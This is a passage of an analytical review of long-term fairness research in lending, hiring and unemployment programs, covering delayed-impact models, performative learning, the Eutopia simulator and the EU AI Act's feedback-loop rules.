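The same fairness rule can narrow a gap between groups or widen it, so some researchers now start with the result they want and look for decisions that lead to it. A regulator who took this approach would care less about whether a bank lends to two groups at equal rates than about whether the groups' savings grow equally afterwards.

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, used Swiss records to show that making predictions fair can conflict with narrowing a gap in outcomes. Public employment offices send some unemployed people on courses, and several countries use computer predictions to help decide who needs attention. In the Swiss data, which cover people who registered as unemployed in 2003, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. The researchers simulated an office that offers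 places first to the people at highest predicted risk. Women had higher predicted risks on average, so they got more places on effective courses and the gap narrowed. When the predictions also had to satisfy statistical parity or equal opportunity, they tended to understate women's risk. Men and women then got similar numbers of places, and the gap hardly changed.

The same predictions could harm women under a different policy. An office that refused training to the people at highest risk, because it considered them hopeless cases, would turn away more women than men. Zezulka and Genin therefore argue that it often makes no sense to call a prediction fair without knowing what decision it will inform. They also point out that an individually fair algorithm, which treats similar people similarly, will stay individually fair after an office adopts it as long as the similarity metric does not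 change. But the office cannot tell from this whether the gap between men and women will grow.

### Improvement within a profit limit

Liu and colleagues, who modelled one round of lending, suggested aiming directly at a group's expected improvement. The bank chooses the policy τ that raises the group's average score most, as long as it gives up no more than a fixed amount of profit, δ:

maximise Δμ(τ), subject to U* − U(τ) ≤ δ.

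Here U(τ) is the bank's expected profit under the policy and U* is the most it could earn. In the earlier example, the bank earns most by lending to 20 of the 100 people in S. Each of the next 30 loans costs it $500 on average and adds 0.075 points to the group's average score. With a limit of $6,000, the bank could make 12 of these loans, which would raise the group's gain from 10.5 to 11.4 points. With a limit of $15,000, it could make all 30, and the gain would reach its maximum of 12.75. A higher limit would change nothing, because further loans would lower the average.

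The bank must know in advance how a loan changes a borrower's score. Suppose it believes that a default lowers a score by 150 points, but the true figure is 250. The 30 extra loans then lower the group's average by 6.75 points, even though the bank thinks it is helping.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) replaces this knowledge with records of what happened to people after earlier decisions, such as their savings rate two years after they applied for a loan. Its method, ELF, reweights the records to estimate the effects of a new model. If the old model lent to a certain kind of applicant 25% of the time and the new one would do so 50% of the time, each recorded loan to such an applicant counts double and each refusal counts two-thirds. ELF chooses a model using part of the records and tests it on the rest. If the test cannot establish with,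 say, 95% confidence that the model meets the target, ELF returns no model.

ELF cannot evaluate loans to people the old model never accepted, which is the selective-labels problem again. It also assumes that the world has not changed since the bank collected the records. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is awkward for long-term effects, because the bank has to wait years to observe them.

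### Learning over many rounds

In reinforcement learning, a program makes decisions, sees the results and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over many rounds. For a lender, the "state" might be the applicants' credit scores, the "action" granting or refusing a loan, and the "reward" the profit. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to add fairness to this process. One of them, "return parity", requires that the expected long-run rewards for two groups differ by no more than a small amount.

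The program does not need a formula for how people change, but it does need to practise making decisions. Practising on real borrowers could harm them, so researchers mostly use simulators, and whoever writes the simulator still has to specify how borrowers change.

### People who respond to the rule

In performative prediction, the population depends on the decision rule applied to it. The decision-maker therefore judges each possible rule by how it would perform on the population after people have responded to that rule.

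This differs from retraining a model whenever the data change. Retraining can settle on a rule that is best for the population it has produced, even though another rule would have produced a better population. The employers in Coate and Loury's model who rejected unclear test results were in this position. With the numbers used earlier, they gained $686 per worker on average, but they would have gained $856 if all of them had accepted unclear results and more people had trained. Finding the better rule requires knowing how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried.

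### The Eutopia lending simulator

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and performative reinforcement learning in an artificial lending market called Eutopia. The market has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from a model of income fitted to US census data. Men start out $13,200 richer on average.

Each person always asks for the same amount, typically around $30,000. A borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan, or $5,100 on $30,000, and the lender earns 18% interest. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan. Neither a default nor a refusal changes the applicant's wealth. In the simulator, each person has a fixed chance of default, from 5% for the richest man and the richest woman to 25% for the poorest of each sex. The lender breaks even when the chance of default is about 15%.

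Richer groups apply more often. If men are 10% richer than the average of the two groups, their basic application rate is 20% higher than if the groups were equally rich, and women's is 20% lower. Each approved loan also briefly raises the group's application rate. A group that gets fewer loans therefore falls behind in wealth, applies less and gets even fewer loans. Even when the lender approved everyone, men's wealth grew ten times as fast as women's.

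Palit and colleagues gave the learning programs two kinds of fairness aim, one based on wealth and the other on equal opportunity. In each case, the aim could be to increase the total for both groups, help the worse-off group or reduce the gap between them. The ordinary program treated the population as fixed, while the performative one accounted for how its decisions would change later applications. After training, each ran for 3,000 episodes of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated every test ten times.

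The table gives average results for the performative program. The last column compares the lender's profit with its profit from the same program run without regard to fairness.

| Aim | Men who never got a loan | Women who never got a loan | Loans per man | Loans per woman | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the wealth gap | 0% | 0% | 243 | 227 | 17% |
| Reduce the wealth gap, with a fixed weight | 1% | 1% | 174 | 161 | 65% |
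| Raise the poorer group's wealth | 0% | 0% | 80 | 790 | 17% |
| Raise total wealth | 6% | 0% | 71 | 512 | 63% |
| Equal opportunity: reduce the gap | 24% | 21% | 318 | 80 | 99% |
| Equal opportunity: help the worse-off group | 26% | 15% | 231 | 191 | 90% |
| Equal opportunity: raise the total | 25% | 17% | 265 | 152 | 90% |

Under equal opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan. The program met its fairness target early and then mostly optimized for profit. When its goal was to reduce the gap, it approved 65% of applications from each sex, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women filed 1.5 million. Women's access to loans rose at first and then declined, because equal approval rates did not help women who had stopped applying.

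When the program aimed to reduce the wealth gap, it had to keep narrowing it, because men's higher application rate kept reopening it. The program approved about three-quarters of applications from both sexes and served everyone, but earned little. Palit and colleagues recovered much of the profit with a second version, which gave the wealth gap a fixed weight instead of adjusting the weight over time. In this version, the lender approved fewer, safer applications and spread loans less evenly within each group. Their claim that the lender keeps two-thirds of its maximum profit applies only to the second version.

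### How much depends on the assumptions

No loan in Eutopia can make a borrower poorer, so the outcome curve never falls. A lender that wants to raise wealth therefore has every reason to lend to everybody, which partly explains the finding that a wealth-based aim served nearly everyone.

A moderate cost of default would not reverse this result. The riskiest borrowers repay 75% of the time and, before counting any cost of default, gain $3,825 on average from a $30,000 loan. The loan would hurt them on average only if a default cost them more than $15,300, three times what they gain by repaying. Liu and colleagues assumed that a default costs borrowers twice what they gain by repaying, and at that ratio every loan in Eutopia would still help on average. But losing a home in a default could easily cost someone more than $15,300, and a lender that cared about borrowers' wealth would then have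 to refuse some of the people it now serves. Palit and colleagues did not vary the cost of default in their robustness tests.

The simulator also gives men and women the same distribution of default risk, even though women start out poorer, so the lender can treat them alike at little cost. If having less wealth made women riskier borrowers, equalising wealth would cost the lender more.

Eutopia's version of equal opportunity is also unusual, because it counts people as creditworthy if a model gives them at least a 50% chance of earning more than $50,000, whether or not they would repay a loan. Even the riskiest borrowers repay three-quarters of the time, so most people who never got a loan would probably have repaid one. A rule based on actual repayment might have treated them differently.

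Even under the best policy, the wealth gap grew in dollar terms. With the fixed weight, it ended at $46,500, more than three times where it started, although average wealth had risen by roughly $750,000. Results also varied widely between runs. With the self-adjusting weight, the gap was $72,000 when the researchers averaged each group's wealth across the ten runs, because men led in some runs and women in others, so the gaps partly canceled out. Within a single run, the gap averaged $252,000. When the researchers doubled the strength of the population's response to lending, the average gap within a run rose to $1.2 million.

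Another result weakens the case for performative learning. Soft actor-critic, another ordinary program, left a wealth gap of only $8,000 when its aim was to reduce the gap, and it earned slightly more than the performative program with the fixed weight. Palit and colleagues did not use it as their main comparison because it learned much the same cutoff whatever its aim. Eutopia therefore supports choosing a wealth-based aim more strongly than it supports the claim that a lender must model people's responses to achieve that aim.

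### When short-term and long-term fairness agree

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) compare how much each group's qualifications, such as credit scores, improve over many rounds, and split the difference into three parts. The first would arise even if the bank refused everyone, for instance because one group's relatives help pay its debts. The second is due to the immediate gains from loans. The third is delayed, because earlier loans change how much people later gain without borrowing again.

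The immediate part is closely connected to benefit fairness, a short-term rule that people who would gain equally from a loan must have equal chances of getting one, whatever their group. The rule resembles individual fairness, with similarity measured by how much each person would gain.

Suppose a loan would raise some people's scores by 20 points and other people's by 5, and the bank lends only to those who would gain 20. If those people make up 60% of each group, both groups gain an average of 12 points per person, and the short-term rule also removes the immediate part of the gap. If they make up 80% of the people outside S but only 40% of S, the average gain is 16 points outside S and 8 points in S. As long as the bank favours the people who would gain most, it can equalise these averages only by giving different chances of a loan to people who would benefit equally.

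In lending simulations based partly on real loan data, Lear and Zhang found that training reduced the immediate part more than the delayed part. Adding benefit fairness reduced the immediate part further but tended to lower the bank's returns. So even where the short-term and long-term aims agree, a bank may meet both aims in its current loans and still leave a gap that grew out of earlier ones.

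### Criteria that conflict in a fixed population

Conflicts between fairness criteria can also disappear when a population adapts. In this example, an employer hires 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal.

| | Outside S | S now | S after catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, per 100 applicants | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Hired, per 100 applicants | 56 | 44 | 56 |
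| Share of those hired who are qualified | 86% | 73% | 86% |

The employer currently violates statistical parity, and its recruits from S are less likely to be qualified. Unless predictions are perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people, known theorems rule out meeting even two of these three criteria together: equal error rates, equal hiring rates and equally qualified recruits. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) treats equal shares of qualified people as a goal the employer can help achieve.

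They prove that, in their model of the labour market, an employer with only one test score cannot do this. Workers decide how much to improve their skills after seeing the hiring cutoff. If members of S start with fewer skills, or find skills harder to acquire, they need a stronger incentive than outsiders, so the employer must set a separate cutoff for them. But equal error rates require the same cutoff for both groups.

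An employer that assesses several skills has more freedom. It can give S a stronger incentive through the skills people can improve, then adjust the weights on the skills they cannot change until the error rates are equal. Somerstep and colleagues prove that such policies can satisfy all the criteria at once, under simplifying assumptions that include normally distributed skills and a single source of disadvantage.

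Somerstep and colleagues suggest that such policies could achieve reform without unequal treatment, which would be valuable where the law forbids unequal treatment. This seems too optimistic, because although hiring rates and error rates would end up equal, the employer would still score the two groups with different weights, which American law would probably treat as explicit discrimination. The rates also become equal only after the workforce has adjusted, and the model ignores what happens to applicants in the meantime. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that the employer must know its policy's long-term effects in advance.

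### Unknown effects and built-in conclusions

Zezulka and Genin argue that an office can forecast some effects from existing records if it states its assumptions. This is their reply to the objection that nobody has such knowledge. Suppose a course lowers the rate of long-term unemployment among certain women from 50% to 39%. If the office sends 60% of these women on the course instead of 20%, their overall rate should fall from 47.8% to 43.4%.

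The forecast holds only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of course and the result. The course must also work as well as before, which it would not if it merely helped graduates take jobs from other applicants. The office must make only the kinds of decisions it has made before, and its policy must not change who becomes unemployed. These are strong assumptions, but a regulator who requires equal selection rates and never checks the results also relies on an unstated forecast.

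Simulations raise a different worry, because their assumptions can determine the conclusion. In Eutopia, richer groups apply more, so even a rule that ignores sex widens the gap, and a rule aimed at wealth is likely to look best. Such a model can still show that equal treatment need not lead to equal results, since one plausible example is enough to refute a general claim. It cannot establish which policy a real bank should adopt.

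Simulations also give conflicting results. According to Palit and colleagues, an earlier lending simulation by Alexander D'Amour and co-authors found that equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run while profit maximisation did not. In Eutopia, the two policies did about equally badly. Data on how refusals affect later applications would help to settle which model is closer to reality.

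### Choosing which future is fair

Even with better forecasts, someone would have to choose what to aim for and how much weight to give future results. In Eutopia, a program designed to help the poorer group gave women ten times as many loans as men, because women overtook men early and the program did not correct the imbalance. In Eutopia's learning programs, a result 200 rounds away is worth only 13% as much as an immediate one.

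In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) argue that decision-makers should state their ethical goal in words before choosing a formula, then find a measure for that goal and model the effects of each policy. Critics can then say whether they reject the goal, the measure or the forecast.

Schwöbel and Remmers' main example is European quotas for women on company boards. A 2013 report for the European Commission listed three goals: helping women compete for opportunities, limiting the career costs of unequal family responsibilities, and balancing representation. A country can achieve statistical parity, which seems the obvious measure of balanced representation, without creating equal conditions for women and men. If the pool of qualified candidates never changes, the country must apply the quota forever. Schwöbel and Remmers conclude that helping women compete is the better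 statement of the goal, since parity should then last without a quota. They admit that this assumes men and women would choose similar careers if they were free to.

Schwöbel and Remmers also consider a danger similar to the catalogue's self-fulfilling prophecy. If companies met a quota by appointing unqualified women, observers might conclude that women in general are poor directors. They reply that this assumes a shortage of qualified women, which they find implausible. In 2019, 46% of women in the EU aged 30 to 34 had completed higher education, compared with 35% of men. These figures make it hard to argue that companies could find no suitable women, although a degree alone does not qualify anyone for a board. More women on boards could also encourage other women to compete for board seats.

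Schwöbel and Remmers expect their approach to suit governments better than companies, which often plan over shorter periods and do not exist mainly to change society. A bank might therefore adopt a long-run aim only if a regulator required it, and the regulator would then have to defend that aim in public.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter the market or come into use. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any such loop. High-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on admission to education.

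This rule would cover a lender whose model keeps learning from its own loans, but not one whose model never changes, even if that lender's loans lowered a group's credit scores. The rule also sets no target for a group's wealth or qualifications. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess individuals but does not mention programs that only predict where crime will occur. The rule may therefore not cover the patrol systems that Ensign and colleagues studied, which are a standard example of a feedback loop.

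Article 10 is broader in one respect, because it also covers systems that do not keep learning. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and testing data for likely biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as lending and hiring, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so providers need to check the timetable in force.

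Other EU law may cover more systems. Zezulka and Genin write that whether an algorithm worsens an existing social inequality is emerging as a central test in non-discrimination law. A court could apply that test to a bank's unchanging model as well as to one that learns.
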